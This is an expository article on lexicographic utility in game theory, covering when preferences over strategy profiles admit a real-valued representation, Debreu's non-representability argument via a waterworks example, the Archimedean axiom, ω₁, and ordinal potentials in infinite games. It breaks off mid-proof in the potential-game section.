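# Lexicographic utility in games with infinite action sets, and when one real number is not enough

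## Preferences over strategy profiles and the numbers that represent them

Lexicographic utility describes preferences by assigning each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare two outcomes, one compares the first numbers on their lists, moves to the second numbers only if the first are equal, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. Economists and game theorists normally use one number per outcome, which is enough in most applications. But some complete and consistent rankings of infinitely many options cannot be represented by a single number per option. This problem can arise even in a small game, because players who may randomise have infinitely many options.

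Game theorists have used single numbers to represent payoffs since the field began. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) suggests that this may be because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their founding book of 1944, expected economic payoffs to become measurable some day, as more and more physical quantities had. Doubts soon arose, and in 1955 Herbert Simon discussed games that pay out vectors (lists of numbers). In 1956 David Blackwell proved a result about vector payoffs. Simon's vectors were only partially ordered, so a player might be unable to compare two of them. Lexicographic utility also departs from the single number, but a player who uses it can compare any two vectors.

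### A game and its equilibria

*Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) defines a strategic game by a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over strategy profiles. A strategy profile is a list with one action for each player. Players rank whole profiles rather than just their own actions because each may care about what the others do. The game is finite if it has finitely many players and each has finitely many actions.

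In one of Osborne's examples, two players each choose B or C. Suppose B and C are cafés, and the players want to meet. In each cell, the first number belongs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Column player: B | Column player: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row player: C** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is an action that a player likes at least as much as any other, given what the other players do. Here the best reply to B is B, and the best reply to C is C. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best reply to the other players' actions, so nobody gains by changing alone. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose B, and also for both to choose C, though both prefer the second.

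Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. A pure action is the special case that puts probability 1 on one action. Suppose the column player goes to B with probability 2/3. The row player then expects a payoff of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from B and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 from C, so every mixture of the two is a best reply. If both players go to B with probability 2/3, they are in a third equilibrium.

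### What the numbers mean

Each player's numbers in the table represent a ranking of the four profiles. Game theorists usually assume that this ranking is a weak order, meaning that the player can compare every pair of options, the comparisons are transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z), and ties are allowed. A real-valued representation of a weak order is a function u that gives each option one real number, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the player prefers x to y.

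Such a function is never unique. Bonanno (2015), an open textbook on game theory, considers a contestant in a television game who cares only about her own winnings. She most prefers to take the whole $100,000, then to share it, and is indifferent between the two outcomes in which she leaves with nothing. The numbers (10, 5, 2, 2), (100, 27, 1, 1) and (1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7) all represent this ranking. The 10 and 5 in the first set do not mean that she finds the whole sum twice as good as half of it.

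The café game shows the limit of this freedom. If each 2 in the table becomes a 9, both players still rank the four profiles as before, their best replies among pure actions stay the same, and both meeting points remain equilibria. But the mixed equilibrium depends on more than the ranking, so it changes. Each player must now go to B with probability 9/10 to keep the other indifferent.

The players' attitude to lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) has changed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave conditions under which a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u. This u is much less arbitrary than Bonanno's. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) note in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* that u is unique up to positive affine transformations, which means that only functions of the form au + b, with a positive, give the same ranking of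 lotteries by expected value. Like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, such a transformation can move the zero and change the unit, but it preserves the ratios of differences, and these ratios describe the person's choices between lotteries. A player with utilities 0, 1 and 2 is indifferent between a certain meeting at B and an even chance of meeting at C or missing each other. With utilities 0, 1 and 9, a one-in-nine chance of meeting at C, and otherwise missing each other, is as good as the certain meeting at B.

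### Countable sets

If the set of options is finite, a representation always exists, because we can assign each option the number of options that are no better than it. This method can fail for infinite sets. If we rank the integers by size, for example, every integer has infinitely many below it.

A small change repairs the method for any countable set, meaning a set whose members can be put in a list, possibly an endless one. Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, describe it with a bar of chocolate. Half of the bar goes on the first option in the list, half of what is left goes on the second, and so on. The options receive weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than one bar. The list can be in any order, regardless of how the options are ranked. The utility of an option is then the total weight of all the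 options that are no better than it, including itself.

This works for every weak order on the set. If x and y tie, then by transitivity the same options are no better than each of them, so their totals are equal. If x is better than y, x's total includes everything in y's total plus x's own piece, which y's total leaves out, so x has the larger total. For Bonanno's contestant, we can list the outcomes as sharing (1/2), losing to the other player (1/4), taking everything (1/8) and both leaving with nothing (1/16). The two outcomes that pay her nothing each get 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. Sharing gets 13/16 and taking everything gets 15/16.

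The result also applies to rankings by priority, so a strict order of priority alone does not rule out representation by a single real number. Suppose a player gives each option whole-number scores from 0 to 9 for safety and comfort, and lets comfort matter only when safety ties. The number 10 × safety + comfort represents that ranking. Even if the scores can be any fractions in that range, the set of pairs is countable, so a representation still exists.

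### The general condition

An uncountable set, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1, has too many members to list. Some rankings of such sets have a real-valued representation and others do not. For example, a player who ranks sums of money by size can use the sum itself as the utility. A weak order has a real-valued representation if and only if it meets a condition that goes back to Gérard Debreu's work of 1954. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, state this condition as the existence of a countable set Z of options such that, whenever x is better than y, some z in Z is no better than x and no worse than y. Such a set is called order-dense.

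The members of Z can be listed one by one, and at least one of them lies between any two options of different rank. For sums of money, Z can be the set of fractions, since there is a fraction between any two different real numbers. "Between" has to include the end points. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) explains that a stricter condition would exclude the natural numbers, whose order has a representation even though no natural number lies strictly between 3 and 4.

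Every representable ranking has such markers. Suppose u represents the ranking. There are only countably many intervals with fractions as end points, so for each one that contains the utility of some option, pick one such option. If some option ranks strictly between x and y, then one of these picks does too. If no option does, the utilities of x and y are the two edges of a gap. Gaps do not overlap and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many of them. Adding one option from the upper edge of each gap completes Z.

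Conversely, the markers are enough to build a representation. Voorneveld and Weibull use an equivalent condition with two markers, d and d′: whenever x is better than y, x is at least as good as d, d is better than d′, and d′ is at least as good as y. Suppose a finite total weight is divided among the markers so that each has a positive share, and the utility of an option is the total weight of the markers no better than it. Then the total for x includes every marker counted for y, and also d, so x has higher utility. The condition uses two markers because a single marker that tied with y would count towards both totals and would not separate them. Instead of this sum, Voorneveld and Weibull use a more refined total, an outer measure, because it also gives the utility function a continuity property that helps to prove that best options exist.

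### Lexicographic order and the Archimedean axiom

The lexicographic order compares two vectors at the first coordinate where they differ, and the vector with the larger number there ranks higher. Three comparisons show how it works:

- (0.501, 0) ranks above (0.5, 1000). The first coordinates differ, so the second ones play no part, however large they are.
- (0.5, 0.8) ranks above (0.5, 0.3), because the first coordinates tie and the second ones decide.
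- (2, 7, 1) ranks above (2, 6, 90). The tie ends at the second coordinate, and the comparison never reaches the third.

A lexicographic utility gives each outcome a vector of payoffs and ranks outcomes by the lexicographic order on those vectors. No single real-valued function can represent this order on pairs of real numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the uncountably many first coordinates would need its own interval of utility values, and the real line contains only countably many disjoint intervals of positive length. Blume and colleagues cite a theorem of John Chipman that every weak order, on any set, has a lexicographic representation by sequences of real numbers. These sequences may have to be transfinite, continuing past every finite position, which limits the theorem's practical use.

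For lotteries, the assumption that keeps such preferences out is the Archimedean axiom. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, state it as follows. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then there are probabilities α and β, with 0 < α < β < 1, such that

βp + (1 − β)r is better than q, and q is better than αp + (1 − α)r.

The expression βp + (1 − β)r stands for the lottery that yields p with probability β and r otherwise. In words, r is never so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs p, and p is never so good that the slightest chance of it outweighs r.

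Chipman's model of a person who fears ruin violates the axiom. This person first minimises the probability of bankruptcy and only then maximises expected wealth. Let p be a wealth of 3 for certain, q a wealth of 2 for certain, and r bankruptcy, with the utility vectors (1, 3), (1, 2) and (0, −1). A lottery with a 99.9% chance of p and a 0.1% chance of r has the expected vector (0.999, 2.996), which ranks below q because 0.999 is less than 1. The same is true for any other probability of p below 1, so no mixture of p and r is better than q. Counting gives a real-valued representation of the three outcomes, so the difficulty arises only when the person also ranks the lotteries.

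Economists have disagreed about how well justified the axiom is. It expresses an old idea in economics, that enough of one good will always compensate a person for giving up some of another. Blume and colleagues also report Marcel Richter's complaint that theorists may have adopted it more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. Much of expected utility theory holds without it. Suppose a person has a weak order over lotteries on n outcomes, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their order (the independence axiom). Then a lexicographic list of at most n − 1 expected utilities represents the person's preferences.

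Another way to express priority is to keep one number per option but allow numbers beyond the reals. To give a priority over b, one might try the formula a + εb with a very small ε. Any positive real ε fails if the first coordinates can be close enough together. For example, with ε = 0.01, the pair (0.5, 1) gets 0.51 and wrongly ranks above (0.501, 0), which gets 0.501. The formula always ranks pairs correctly if ε is infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. Blume and colleagues note that preferences without the Archimedean axiom have a "numerical" representation if one counts infinitesimals as numbers.

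### Where infinity enters a game

Players may have infinitely many pure actions. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of competing firms, which Osborne uses as an example, each firm may produce any nonnegative quantity, so there are uncountably many strategy profiles. A numerical representation is then no longer guaranteed, and exists only if the player's ranking satisfies Debreu's condition. The firms' rankings satisfy this condition because firms rank profiles by profit, which is already a real number.

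Even a game with finitely many actions has a continuum of mixed strategies. In the café game, a mixed strategy is the probability of going to B, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Each player's ranking of the four profiles has a real-valued representation, but a ranking of the lotteries over those profiles may not, as the example of the person who fears ruin shows.

A player can also be uncertain over an infinite set. Blume and colleagues treat the possible choices of the other players as the states of the world to which a player assigns probabilities. A player with only two actions may face an opponent who can pick any point on a line, so the player's beliefs range over infinitely many states. Vectors can appear here without any ranking of payoffs. In a lexicographic probability system, which the 1991 paper uses, the player has one ordinary utility function and an ordered list of probability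 distributions, and the later distributions only break ties. Blume and colleagues proved their representation theorem for a finite set of states, so it does not cover an opponent with infinitely many actions.

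## A choice on the unit interval with a second criterion to break ties

The manager of a waterworks chooses the purity of the water, a number x from 0 to 1, where 1 is the purest. At the same time, the mayor decides whether to praise the manager in public (b = 1) or not (b = 0). The manager wants the purest water possible, and praise never makes up for a loss of purity, however slight. But if two profiles have the same x, she prefers the one with praise.

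The manager, player 1, therefore ranks the profiles (x, b) by x first and by b second. For example, (0.501, 0) ranks above (0.5, 1), which ranks above (0.5, 0). This ranking is a weak order with no ties. The vector (x, b), compared lexicographically, represents it, but no real-valued function does.

### Debreu's argument

Gérard Debreu proved this in 1954 for a similar ranking, and Banerjee (2018) gives a more general form of the proof in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*. For the waterworks, the proof goes as follows.

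1. Suppose some function u represents the manager's ranking. She prefers praise at every x, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The numbers between these two values form an interval of positive length, I(x).
2. Let x′ be greater than x. She prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so u(x′, 0) is greater than u(x, 1). The whole of I(x′) therefore lies above the whole of I(x), and the two intervals do not overlap.
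3. Each I(x) contains a fraction that lies in none of the others. But the fractions are countable and the numbers from 0 to 1 are not, so u cannot exist.

The proof assumes nothing about the form of u, which need not be continuous or have a formula. It also assumes little about the ranking. Banerjee's version covers many pairs of criteria, provided the second breaks ties at uncountably many levels of the first. One of his examples is a person who wants the largest total of two goods and, among equal totals, the most even split. No real-valued function represents that ranking either.

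*On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) reaches the same result by considering the jumps that u would have to make. If b stays at 0 while x grows from 0 to 1, u(x, 0) rises from u(0, 0) to u(1, 0). For every x′ above x, however close, u(x′, 0) has to exceed u(x, 1), so at each x below 1 the function must jump by at least the length of I(x). If the total rise is 1, at most ten jumps can be 1/10 or larger, at most a hundred can be 1/100 or larger, and so on. There can therefore be only countably many jumps, but u would need one at each of the uncountably many x below 1.

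Debreu's general condition from the previous section gives the same answer. No profile ranks between (x, 0) and (x, 1), so an order-dense set would have to contain at least one of the two for every x, which makes it uncountable. *Representable Lexicographic Products* (Giarlotta, 2004) calls such a pair of neighbours a jump and uses an equivalent condition for rankings without ties. Some countable set of options must have a member strictly between any two options that are not neighbours, and there must be at most countably many jumps. The manager's ranking meets the first requirement, because the profiles in which x is a fraction form such a set, but it fails the second because it has a jump at every x.

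A real-valued utility function can have countably many jumps. Suppose the manager cared about praise only when x is a fraction. Give each fraction a positive weight, with a finite total, as in the chocolate-bar construction. Then let u(x, b) be x plus the weights of all fractions below x, plus the weight of x itself if x is a fraction and b = 1. This function represents the modified ranking.

### Reversing the priorities

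Now suppose the manager cares about praise first and purity second. The function 2b + x represents this ranking. Profiles without praise get utilities from 0 to 1, profiles with praise get utilities from 2 to 3, and within each group purer water gives a higher utility.

Both rankings order the same profiles by the same two criteria. Putting praise first requires two separate intervals on the real line, one for each value of b, while putting purity first requires a separate interval for each x.

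Shi and colleagues prove a general rule for cases in which every combination of levels is possible and each criterion has a real-valued representation on its own. A lexicographic ranking then has a real-valued representation if and only if every criterion except possibly the last has countably many levels. An endless list of criteria has no last member, so every criterion in it must have countably many levels.

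To see why countably many levels are harmless in first place, suppose that the first criterion r can be any fraction and the second criterion y any real number. Give each fraction r a weight w(r) so that the weights have a finite total. Each fraction then gets its own stretch of the line, with length w(r), above the stretches of all lower fractions. The second criterion has to fit inside that stretch. Shi and colleagues use the function e^y/(1 + e^y), which climbs from 0 towards 1 as y runs through all the real numbers. The utility of (r, y) is

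(total weight of the fractions below r) + w(r) × e^y/(1 + e^y).

If y comes first and r second, no real-valued function represents the ranking, even though r takes only countably many values and y itself represents the ranking for any one of them. The waterworks example shows the same thing with two values. The payoff x represents the manager's ranking of the profiles with praise and her ranking of those without, but no real-valued function represents her ranking of the two groups together.

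Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, builds rankings of the plane that have no ties and yet have a real-valued representation. So the failure is not due to the number of distinctions the manager makes, nor to squeezing two dimensions into one, an explanation that Mandler finds in textbooks and shows to be wrong. For points (x, y) of the unit square, his construction uses yes-or-no questions of the form "Is x at least r?" and "Is y at least r?", with one of each for every fraction r. There are countably many questions, so they can be put in a list. Of any two points, the one ranked higher is the one with the answer "yes" to the first question on the list where their answers differ.

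Any two different points differ on some question, because a fraction lies between any two different real numbers. The utility of a point is the sum of 1/3 for a "yes" to question one, 1/9 for a "yes" to question two, 1/27 for a "yes" to question three, and so on. A "yes" to one question adds twice as much as all later questions combined, so the first question on which two points differ decides which has the higher utility. This utility is discontinuous in every region of the square, but it gives each point its own number and always ranks more of one good above less if the amount of the other is the same. Although real numbers can separate all the points of a square in this way, they cannot leave a gap at each of uncountably many levels.

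### Why a small weight fails

In his own example, Debreu ranked bundles of goods by the quantity of one good and broke ties by the quantity of the next. On the unit square, this is the lexicographic order on the points (x, y). The profiles of the waterworks game are the points of the square with y = 0 or y = 1, so a function that represented the order on the whole square would also represent the manager's ranking.

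As with the formula a + εb, a very small weight on the second criterion still ranks some profiles wrongly. With u = x + 0.001y, for example, the profile (0.4995, 1) gets 0.5005 and wrongly beats (0.5, 0), which gets 0.5. The same error occurs for any positive weight w up to 1, because the profile (0.5 − w/2, 1) gets 0.5 + w/2.

A small weight does work if x can take only the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. Two different values of x are then at least 1/n apart. With a weight of 1/(2n), the second criterion adds at most half that gap, which is too little to overturn a difference in x but enough to break a tie. If the waterworks can measure purity only to three decimal places, n is 1,000, and x + 0.0005b represents the manager's ranking exactly.

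The weight on the second criterion has to shrink as the grid becomes finer. If we halve the step from 1/n to 1/(2n) but keep the old weight of 1/(2n), the second criterion is worth exactly one new step. Then (x, 1) and (x + 1/(2n), 0) tie, although the manager prefers the second. A weight of 1/(2n) gives a correct formula for each grid with step 1/n, but the formulas approach u = x as n grows. This limit doesn't represent the manager's preferences, because it gives (x, 0) and (x, 1) the same number.

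If x can be any fraction, no single weight works. A representation still exists because the set of profiles is countable, but the bonus for praise has to vary with x. If x can be any real number from 0 to 1, even a separate bonus for each x fails, by Debreu's argument, so a weight that always worked would have to be infinitesimal.

### What player 1 can act on

In the waterworks game the manager and the mayor choose at the same time, so the manager cannot affect b. She compares (x, b) only with profiles (x′, b), and the payoff x ranks all of these correctly. Her best reply is x = 1 whether or not the mayor praises her. Nothing changes if the mayor randomises, because the chance of praise is then the same for every x.

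Suppose the mayor dislikes high water bills, purer water costs more, and the mayor prefers to praise the manager if x is at most 1/2 and to stay silent otherwise. The game then has one equilibrium in pure actions, (1, 0). This equilibrium is the same whether the manager's utility is the vector (x, b) or the single number x.

The same method works in any game where, for each combination of the others' actions, some real-valued function represents the player's ranking of her own actions. We can join these functions, one for each combination, into a single payoff function. It may misrank two profiles in which the others act differently, but a player choosing a reply never compares such profiles.

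If we want to preserve only the pure equilibria, we can use an even cruder coding. A player gets utility 1 if her action is a best reply to the others' actions, and 0 otherwise. As long as a best reply always exists, the actions with the highest utility are exactly the best replies, so the game has the same pure equilibria as before.

The condition matters if the manager can choose any purity below 1 but not 1 itself. She then has no best reply, because she can always do slightly better, and the game has no pure equilibrium. Under the crude coding, every x gives her a payoff of 0, so every x counts as optimal. The profile (0.3, 1) becomes an equilibrium of the recoded game, although the manager would like to raise x. Using x itself as the payoff avoids this false equilibrium. We can also repair the crude coding. A player without a best reply must have infinitely many actions, so we can assign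 payoffs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on to an infinite sequence of them and 0 to the rest, which leaves no action with the highest payoff.

Real numbers can therefore always record which profiles are pure equilibria. But the crude coding does not distinguish a poor reply from a nearly optimal one. The distinction matters if players improve step by step, or if we look for a potential, which has to rise whenever any one player gains by changing her action.

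The tie-breaker can affect best replies if a player controls it herself. In *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, Knoblauch (2003) mentions games, studied by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in 1992, in which players care first about their payoff and then about the simplicity of their strategy. In the waterworks, the manager might choose between a simple treatment process and a complicated one that yields equally pure water. At x = 1, both are best replies if only the payoff x matters, but only the simple process is a best reply if the manager breaks ties by simplicity. Since this best reply exists, it can still be identified by the coding with 1 and 0.

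### Commitments and comparisons between equilibria

The ranking across different values of b matters once the manager can influence b. Suppose she announces an x that she cannot change, and the mayor decides after hearing it. She now receives praise only if x is at most 1/2. The table compares the manager who puts purity first with one who puts praise first.

| | Purity first, then praise | Praise first, then purity |
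|---|---|---|
| Best reply if the mayor is silent | x = 1 | x = 1 |
| Best reply if the mayor praises | x = 1 | x = 1 |
| Pure equilibrium if both choose at once | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Best commitment | x = 1, which leads to (1, 0) | x = 1/2, which leads to (1/2, 1) |

With b fixed, the two managers agree on every comparison, so the payoff x describes both of them when the players choose simultaneously. But x gives the wrong commitment for the manager who puts praise first, because she prefers (1/2, 1) to (1, 0), while x assigns these profiles 1/2 and 1. The coding with 1 and 0 leads to the same error. The function 2b + x gives the right commitment for her.

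The manager who puts purity first has no such function over all profiles, but she does not need one in this commitment problem. Each x leads to a single response by the mayor, so the manager never has to compare (x, 0) with (x, 1), and the payoff x ranks all her commitments correctly.

Equilibria can differ only in b. If the mayor is indifferent between praising the manager and not, both (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria. The manager prefers the second, but the payoff x is 1 in both. Assigning the two equilibria different numbers would represent her preference, and real numbers can represent her ranking of any countable collection of equilibria.

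The difficulty returns when the manager compares a continuum of equilibria. Suppose the law caps purity at c, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and the mayor is still indifferent. For every cap, the game has two equilibria, (c, 0) and (c, 1). A manager who negotiates over the cap and also cares which equilibrium will follow has to rank all these pairs together. This ranking is the same as the original one, so no real-valued function represents it. She can still compare any two equilibria using the vector (c, b), and she still has a favourite, (1, 1).

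### How many coordinates are enough

Two coordinates are enough for the waterworks. In *The representability number of a chain*, Giarlotta (2005) studies how few real numbers per option can represent a ranking that has no ties. The minimum is 1 if a real-valued representation exists, 2 for a ranking by a real number and then by 0 or 1, and n for a lexicographic ranking by n real numbers.

A ranking can need fewer coordinates than it has criteria. Suppose a manager runs two waterworks and ranks outcomes first by the purity x at the main one, then by praise b for it, then by the purity x′ at the other, and last by praise b′ for that one. In the middle two criteria, praise comes before purity, so they fit into one number, 2b + x′, and the vector (x, 2b + x′, b′) represents the ranking. Giarlotta proves that two coordinates would not be enough.

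This count treats a criterion with a continuum of levels as a single step. Mandler objects that such criteria can hide how complex a ranking is, and measures length by counting yes-or-no questions instead. Ten questions are enough for a ranking with 1,000 levels, because ten answers can form 1,024 patterns. If a ranking has a continuum of levels and a real-valued representation u, an endless list of questions is enough, with one question, "Is u at least r?", for each fraction r.

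For the manager who puts purity first, the questions "Is x at least r?" settle every comparison between different values of x. But they don't separate (0.5, 0) from (0.5, 1), so a question about praise is also needed, and it must come after the whole infinite list. If it came tenth, for example, it would wrongly decide between some profiles whose purity differs too little for the first nine questions to separate, just as a small weight on praise would.

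If praise has priority, the question about it comes before the endless list. Every question in the combined list still has only finitely many before it, and Mandler proves that any such list of yes-or-no questions yields a real-valued representation, by sums like the one with thirds and ninths. Putting the question about praise after all the others makes a real-valued representation impossible.

Debreu's ranking of the unit square needs only two infinite lists of questions, first all those about x and then all those about y. Mandler concludes that the ranking is fairly easy to represent, despite its reputation, because countably many questions rank a continuum of points. But asking the questions is an impractical way to decide, because a person who could do nothing else would have to finish the whole list about x before discovering that two options tie on it. Someone who can see at once that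 two values of x are equal does not have this problem.

### Teams and continuity

A group may have such preferences even if no reasonable individual does. Knoblauch imagines a team of executives choosing between two alternatives. The top executive decides unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the choice to her second in command, and so on down the line. Each executive has an ordinary real-valued utility function. The team's ranking has a lexicographic representation, with one coordinate for each executive, but it may have no real-valued one. A waterworks in which an engineer decides by purity and passes ties to a press officer would rank profiles exactly as the manager does.

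Knoblauch asks when the coordinates can be continuous, so that options close together in the ranking get vectors close together. Her Example 1 is almost the same as the manager's ranking, except that x must be greater than 0 rather than at least 0, and it has no continuous lexicographic representation.

The vector (x, b) jumps at (0.5, 0). The profiles (0.49, 1), (0.499, 1), (0.4999, 1) and so on approach (0.5, 0) from below and eventually pass every profile ranked below it. Their second coordinate is always 1, but at (0.5, 0) it is 0. Knoblauch proves that no other pair of coordinates avoids such jumps.

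Her general result is that a ranking with a lexicographic representation has a continuous one if and only if every option has a neighbourhood in which a real-valued function represents the ranking. The manager's ranking fails this condition at (0.5, 0). Every neighbourhood of that point contains both (x, 0) and (x, 1) for all x in some stretch just below 0.5, and Debreu's argument shows that no real-valued function represents the ranking there. The unit square without its edges, ranked by x and then by y, meets the condition, because each point has a neighbourhood on its own vertical line, where y represents the ranking. The vector (x, y) is therefore a continuous representation, although this ranking has no real-valued representation either. In this respect, the manager's ranking, with only two levels of the second criterion, is worse behaved than one with a continuum of them.

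### Rankings that no countable list can represent

Some rankings need far longer vectors. A ranking without ties is well-ordered if every non-empty collection of options has a lowest member. The whole numbers from 0 upwards are well-ordered by size, but the numbers from 0 to 1 are not, because the collection of those above 0 has no lowest member.

The first uncountable ordinal, ω₁, is a well-ordered ranking of uncountably many options in which each option has only countably many below it. Every uncountable well-ordered ranking contains a copy of ω₁. For any countable collection of options in ω₁, some option ranks above them all, because the collection and everything below its members form a countable set, while ω₁ is uncountable.

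No real-valued function represents ω₁. Let f be any real-valued function that never falls as we move up the ranking. For each fraction q that f exceeds somewhere, mark the lowest option at which it does so. There are only countably many marks, so some option β lies above them all. If f rose beyond β, from f(γ) to f(δ), some fraction q would lie between these values. The lowest option at which f exceeds q would then be above γ, and so above β, which contradicts the choice of β. So f is constant beyond β and cannot represent ω₁.

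Suppose that a list of real coordinates represents ω₁ lexicographically. The first coordinate never falls as we move up the ranking, so it is constant beyond some option β₁. Since the first coordinates all tie beyond β₁, the second coordinate never falls there, so it is constant beyond some β₂. The same argument applies to the third coordinate beyond β₂, and so on. If the list is countable, some option lies above all of β₁, β₂, β₃ and the rest, and all the options beyond it have the same vector. But the ranking has no ties, so no countable list can represent it.

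The argument still works if the list continues past every finite position, as long as it remains countable. Before each new coordinate, we can again find an option beyond which all the earlier coordinates are constant. Giarlotta proves that ω₁ needs a list of length ω₁, and Mandler proves the same for yes-or-no questions.

In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) argues that comparability and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function, even with a single good, and that in some cases uncountably many real components are needed. He criticizes finance textbooks for getting this wrong, citing Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, who held that the two conditions are enough.

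The same problem can arise with a single good, because a person need not prefer more of it to less. Let the quantity 2b + x stand for the waterworks profile (x, b), and rank quantities as the manager ranks profiles. The quantity 2.3 then comes immediately above 0.3 and below 0.31. This ranking is strange, but it is complete and transitive, and no real-valued function represents it.

The waterworks ranking and ω₁ lack a real-valued utility function for different reasons. *The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference* (2002) proves that every ranking without ties and without a real-valued representation belongs to at least one of four classes. Long chains contain a copy of ω₁ or of its reverse. Planar chains are like parts of the plane ranked by one coordinate and then by the other, and the manager's ranking is one of these. The other two classes,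 Aronszajn-like and Souslin chains, come from set theory. Giarlotta shows that Aronszajn and Souslin lines also need vectors of length ω₁, although they contain no copy of ω₁, so well-ordered rankings are not the only ones that need an uncountable length. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether Souslin lines exist.

Chipman's *The Foundations of Utility* (1960) covers every weak order because it sets no limit on the length of its transfinite vectors, which may have uncountably many coordinates. Mandler describes a simple way to build them. Each option z has its own coordinate, which is 1 for every option at least as good as z and 0 for every other option. If x is better than y, the coordinate for x is 1 in x's vector and 0 in y's. By transitivity, no coordinate is 0 for x and 1 for y, so the first coordinate on which they differ always favours x. If x and y tie, their vectors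 are identical.

This proves that a representation exists, but it may be no simpler than the ranking itself. It uses as many questions as there are options. For the waterworks that is uncountably many, although a countably infinite list plus one more question would be enough. Whenever two options differ, there must also be a first question on which they differ, so the list of questions must be well-ordered. A theorem of set theory guarantees that any set can be listed this way but, as Mandler notes, gives no method for constructing the list.

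According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), Chipman held that utility is by nature a lexicographic vector, and he preferred this form even where a real-valued function exists. He pointed out that a real-valued function requires a countable order-dense set of options, and that countability has no intuitive economic meaning. He also gave a condition, the Axiom of Substitution, under which one component is enough. No single component can represent the manager's ranking, so that ranking must violate the axiom.

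## Games with infinite strategy sets that have a ranking but no real-valued potential

In the waterworks game, the obstacle was in one player's own ranking. A similar obstacle can arise when every player has a real-valued payoff, if we look for a single ranking of strategy profiles that rises whenever any player changes her strategy to raise her own payoff. Game theorists call a function that gives such a ranking a potential.

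### What a potential does

A move is a change of action by one player while the others keep theirs, and an improving move raises that player's payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potentials in 1996 as real-valued functions P on strategy profiles. In the café game both players receive the same payoff in each cell, so this common payoff is a potential. It is 0 at (B, C), where either player can raise it by moving to a meeting point. From there, no single player can raise it further.

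Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, sets out three kinds of potential. When one player changes strategy, an exact potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction, and it stays constant if the payoff does. A generalised ordinal potential also has to rise if the payoff rises, but it may rise, fall or stay constant if the payoff is unchanged.

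No potential exists if improving moves form a cycle. Suppose the row player wants to meet the column player, who wants to avoid her. From (B, B), the column player moves to C, the row player follows, the column player returns to B, and the row player follows again. A potential P would have to increase with each of these four moves, which is impossible because the players are back at (B, B), where P has its original value.

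A finite game has a generalised ordinal potential unless it contains a cycle of improving moves. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2026) gives a short proof of this known result, using the longest sequence of improving moves from each profile. Without cycles, no sequence visits a profile twice, so a longest one exists. If an improving move leads from x to y, the longest sequence from x is at least one move longer than the longest from y. The negative of this length therefore rises with every improving move, which makes it a generalised ordinal potential. A profile where the potential is highest has no improving moves, so it is an equilibrium in pure actions.

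With infinitely many actions, a potential no longer guarantees an equilibrium. In an example that Voorneveld takes from Henk Norde and Stef Tijs, two players choose positive whole numbers i and j and receive i − j and j − i. The sum i + j is an exact potential, but each player can always gain by choosing a larger number.

### Weak cycles and the order condition

Voorneveld and Norde (1996) showed in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* that a game has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycles and its strategy profiles meet an order condition. The order condition always holds when there are countably many strategy profiles.

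A weak improvement cycle is a sequence of moves that returns to its starting profile, in which no mover loses and at least one gains. Suppose player 1 receives 1 in one cell of a two-by-two game and 0 in the other three, while player 2 receives 0 everywhere. Player 1 gains by moving into the cell that pays 1. Player 2, then player 1, then player 2 can move through the other two cells and back to the start, and none of these moves changes the mover's payoff. An ordinal potential would have to rise on the first move and stay constant on the other three, yet return to its starting value, so none exists. Player 1's payoff is still a generalised ordinal potential.

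The order condition requires a real-valued function that is higher at profile y than at profile x whenever players can get from x to y by a sequence of moves in which no mover loses and at least one gains. The function must also take the same value at profiles connected by moves that leave the mover indifferent.

If there are countably many profiles, we can build this function using the weights from the chocolate-bar construction. Let P(x) be the total weight of x and all profiles from which players can reach x through moves that never make the mover worse off. If a move from x to y benefits the mover, every profile that leads to x also leads to y. The profile y counts towards P(y) but not P(x), because a way back from y to x would complete a weak cycle. So P(y) is greater than P(x). If the mover is indifferent, x and y lead to each other, so P(x) and P(y) are equal.

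Voorneveld and Norde also found a game with uncountably many profiles that has no improvement cycles and no real-valued potential. One player chooses from all the real numbers. The following game shows how this can happen. Player 2 chooses any real number y and receives y. Player 1 chooses 0 or 1. She receives 0 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, she receives 1 if y is irrational and −1 if y is rational.

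This game has no weak cycles. Lowering y always makes player 2 worse off, so the players cannot return to a profile once y has risen. While y stays the same, player 1 strictly prefers one of her actions, so she moves at most once.

1. At an irrational y, player 1 gains by switching from 0 to 1, so P(1, y) is greater than P(0, y). Let I(y) be the interval between them.
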